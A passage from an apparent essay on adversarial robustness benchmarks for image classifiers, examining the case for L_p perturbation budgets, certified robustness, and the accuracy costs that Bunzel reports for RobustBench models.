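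Results are comparable when everyone uses the same perturbation set, whatever its shape. A benchmark could publish a list of unequal limits for the input dimensions along with its test images, and scores would be just as comparable, but researchers would first have to agree on the list.

### Is a failure on tiny changes a fault in any case?

Mangal and colleagues call L_p robustness a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses. They grant that the threat model is too weak, because real attackers can make other changes, and also too strong, because it assumes control over every part of the input. They defend the requirement because, whatever an attacker can do, a model that fails it is using the wrong concepts. They describe a classifier that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture and the training data linked tennis balls with dogs. That classifier may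 score well, but it has the same fault as one whose answer changes when a meaningless pattern is added to the input.

This is the strongest argument, as long as the perturbation has no meaning. That is safe to assume for changes too small for a camera to record. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it is mostly true, but the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues found exceptions. Also, while failing shows that a model has a fault, a model that passes may still ignore changes that matter, as the certified MNIST network did.

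A minimal requirement must also have few drawbacks to be worth imposing. Papers on robustness rarely compare their models with ordinary classifiers, so Bunzel did this for 186 models from RobustBench.

| Leaderboard | Models | Average accuracy on unaltered images | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind an ordinary model of the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L_2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
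| CIFAR-10, L_∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, L_∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L_∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairer comparison, but on the three CIFAR leaderboards it covers fewer than half of the models, since nobody has published ordinary results for many of the architectures. The loss of accuracy has shrunk over time, but the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under L_∞ still average an error rate of 6.35% on unaltered images, against 0.5% for the best ordinary model. In the test set attack of Gilmer and colleagues, an attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model misclassifies one. This would take about 16 tries on average against the robust models and 200 against the ordinary one.

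Bunzel compares the accuracy lost through adversarial training to an insurance premium, and suggests that losing 2 points may be acceptable where losing 10 is not. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an L_p attacker is. The argument that failing on tiny perturbations is a fault regardless of the attacker is therefore a good reason to test for such failures, but not enough to decide whether to train against them.

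### Does the robustness carry over?

Defenders of L_p budgets also point to benefits other than robustness within the L_p ball. RobustBench lists transfer to new tasks, interpretability, generalisation and robustness to unseen perturbations as reasons L_p robustness is still interesting. Mangal and colleagues give a similar list.

The evidence is mixed on whether training against L_p attacks helps with perturbations not used in training. RobustBench also ranks models on common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. According to its documentation, as mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, an ordinary network classifies 73.5% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly. A network trained against L_∞ attacks reaches 82.8% and one trained against L_2 attacks 88.2%, though both are larger than the ordinary network and had extra training images. The best model, which comes from work on corruptions, reaches 92.8%.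 Under heavy fog alone, L_∞-trained networks did worse than the ordinary one. On a sample of 1,000 images, the ordinary network got 74.4% right, and three L_∞-trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8%.

L_∞ training also did little against the spatial attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. The L_∞ score is a poor guide to robustness against fog or small shifts, so it is better to measure that robustness directly.

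### What certificates need from the threat model

Mangal and colleagues' other main argument is that L_p balls provide the exactly defined set that a proof needs. Without proofs, attackers keep breaking defenses and defenders keep building new ones, but a certificate ends this cycle for inputs in its set.

L_p budgets allow proofs about a model's accuracy under attack on a whole population of inputs. Suppose the true label stays the same within ε of every input. A certificate at x guarantees that the model gives the same label to every x + δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, so if the model is right about x, it is right about all of them. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on accuracy against any attack within the budget.

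The second assumption is weaker, because distances between real images do not guarantee it, and Jacobsen and colleagues found MNIST digits for which it fails. The proof also does not depend on the shape of the ball, so it works for a box with unequal limits or an ellipsoid, as long as the true label stays constant inside.

Fixed norms have an advantage once a system is in use, when the defender receives x′ and doesn't know the original x. Mangal and colleagues describe a system that answers only if it can certify the same prediction everywhere within ε of x′, and otherwise refuses. This works because distance is the same in both directions, so if x′ is within ε of x, then x is within ε of x′ and gets the same answer. A norm with fixed unequal weights also has this property.

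A local threat model can lose the symmetry of an L_p budget, under which an attacker who can change x into x′ can also change x′ back into x. Suppose an input has a single pixel, and the Projected Displacement model stores one image of another class, with value 1. At a threshold of 1, an attacker may darken the pixel from 0.8 to 0, because that moves it away from the other class, but may not brighten it from 0 to 0.8. A certificate for the set of changes allowed from 0 therefore doesn't cover the original 0.8. The defender would have to certify every input from which an attacker could have reached x′, which is a harder set to describe.

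Mangal and colleagues also reject distances measured by a second neural network, since an attacker could fool the classifier and that network at once. A certificate covering all inputs within such a distance would still be valid for that set, but these sets are hard to search and harder to certify.

Even L_p certificates take a lot of computation. Mangal and colleagues cite methods that need up to five minutes per input to settle at most 80% of cases on a small, already trained network. They recommend building the certificate into training by limiting how fast the network's output can change with its input. They argue that if the classes are far enough apart, some function with such a limit is both perfectly accurate and robust, so in theory accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

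Finding that function is difficult. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from 2020, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% under L_∞ at 8/255. AutoAttack lowers the model's accuracy to 32.64%, so future attacks can lower it by at most another 0.4 points. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and more than 90 other models on the list have higher accuracy under attack.

### Who chooses the weights?

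An L_∞ limit of 8/255 can't be tuned to one model, but a defender who sets their own limits can choose ones that suit the model. When Erdemir and colleagues changed the set of allowed perturbations, the certified detection rate of one spam detector more than doubled, with no change to the detector. The risk of limits that favor the model is especially high when the weights come from the model itself, for example from heat maps of the regions it uses.

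The choice among L_p norms also leaves developers some freedom. One 2023 training recipe for WideResNet-70-16 reaches 70.69% robust accuracy on the L_∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 and 84.97% on the L_2 leaderboard, with a separate network trained for each norm. The leaderboards keep developers from choosing a norm and budget that favor their own model because someone else fixed both before the model existed. Unequal limits would protect equally well if an outside body published them in advance and based them on prices or human vision, not on any entrant's model. Inside a language model, even a uniform budget lacks this protection because the developer's own training sets the scale of the activations.

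### What recent critics would change

The two critiques from 2026 accept L_p norms but object to how researchers report results. Scionis and colleagues want rankings that don't depend on a single ε, and Bunzel wants every table to include an ordinary model's accuracy. Neither critique proposes different limits for different pixels.

RobustBench began with L_p robustness because it was the most studied area, according to a 2020 version of its site, which also announced plans to extend the benchmark to other perturbation sets. It has since added common corruptions, including a set in 2022 that uses the geometry of the scene, but these are fixed changes that no attacker chooses. The adversarial leaderboards for images still use only L_∞ and L_2. Researchers have to use those two norms to compare a new defence with earlier ones, and their results give the next group more reason to do the same.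 Sen and colleagues had already found this habit in 2019.
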